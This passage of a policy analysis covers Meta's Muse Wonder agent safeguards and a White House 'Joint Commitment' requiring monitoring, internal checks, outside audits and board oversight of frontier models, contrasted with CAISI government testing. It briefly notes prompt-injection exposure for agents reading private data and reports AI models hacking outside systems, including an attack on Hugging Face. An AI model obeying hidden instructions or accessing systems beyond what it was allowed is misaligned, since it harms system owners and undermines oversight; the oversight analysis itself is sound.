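Meta's safety findings for Muse Wonder are less detailed than those it published with Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the model card, a short document about a model's uses and risks. Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in all three areas once they were applied. The article does not mention a high rating for hacking. This may just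 be an omission, since it would be odd if a more capable model were less dangerous at hacking than Muse Spark 1.1.

On 12 October Meta promised to publish a full report on Muse Wonder "soon", with additional safety evaluations. The April report had come out 20 days after the model it covered, and the July report on the day of the model's release. It is unclear whether Meta has since published the Muse Wonder report. Pogorelec's account of the safety findings does not name any outside tester, private or governmental.

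Muse Wonder also needs careful testing because an agent that reads someone's messages, calendar and private documents is exposed to hidden instructions like those CAISI tried on GLM-5.2. Meta trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission, and recommends that a person confirm any action that cannot be undone. Meta also acknowledges that the model makes mistakes in multi-step reasoning, which is a serious limitation in an agent.

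The August framework is more likely to cover Muse Wonder than any other Meta model. Meta offers it as a service and calls it state of the art, and its chemical and biological rating would make it count as a national security risk if officials define that term broadly. No report says that Meta submitted it for review. Constantin notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, a decision that affects how it must file in Europe. That decision could also affect the American review, since the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

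### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, two weeks before Muse Wonder came out, Meta made a public promise about outside checks. At the White House, Zuckerberg and Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of five other companies also signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

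Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which is about a page long. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
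2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The wording on hacking closely matches the incidents that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed.

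The third layer is most similar to a CAISI agreement, but CAISI measures what a model can do, sometimes with its safeguards removed, while the auditor would check whether the company's controls work as the company intends. The auditor could in principle do that without measuring how well the model hacks. The table lists the other differences.

| | CAISI agreement | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
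| Who examines | Government evaluators | The company's own teams and an outside auditor |
| What they examine | The model, mainly for national security risks | The company's controls on its models |
| When | Before and after release | During training and deployment |
| Who gets the results | The government, with feedback to the developer | A committee of the company's board |
| Access to secret knowledge | Yes, through other agencies | None promised |
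| Parties | One developer and CAISI | Six companies and the president |

The Joint Commitment and the CAISI agreements are separate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed both. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Joint Commitment, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment but have no known CAISI agreement. A company might be able to name CAISI as its outside evaluator, since the third point does not require the evaluator to be private, though nobody seems to have proposed this.

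The first layer mostly describes what Meta already does, but the others could change more. Under Meta's framework, the chief AI officer, who runs the lab that builds the models, can also approve their release. A truly independent board committee would give someone else a say, though Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board that would appoint it. The third point does not define an independent auditor. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, which tested Muse Spark in April, so it would be hard to call Scale independent.

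### "Morally binding"

Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The commitment's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as considering making the agreement legally binding, which goes further than the text.

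Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that mislead the public, so it is probably the agency best placed to punish a broken promise of this kind.

He argued that the companies should police themselves because models are complex and it is "very hard" for an outsider to examine them. Yet his own Commerce Department runs a centre, CAISI, that does this, and three months earlier it had been pressing Meta for access. The difficulty is real, but it better supports giving CAISI more staff and access than leaving the work to the developers.

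Defenders of the accord differ on how much it achieves. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says Sacks treated the matter as settled. Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. Zuckerberg said that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Amodei, who has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, also called it "a start" but said that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion.

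Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. On the day of the signing, The New York Times lent his view some support by reporting that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

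The second and fourth layers are meant to give worried employees a team with authority and a route to the board. But executives who can ignore a warning can also appoint a weak team or choose a lenient auditor, and the accord has no penalty for doing so. A lawsuit might have more effect. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

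The new text is more specific than Meta's July 2023 promise of independent testing about who inside the company is responsible for the controls. Meta can still choose its own auditor, and none of the four points requires it to publish the findings or show them to the government.
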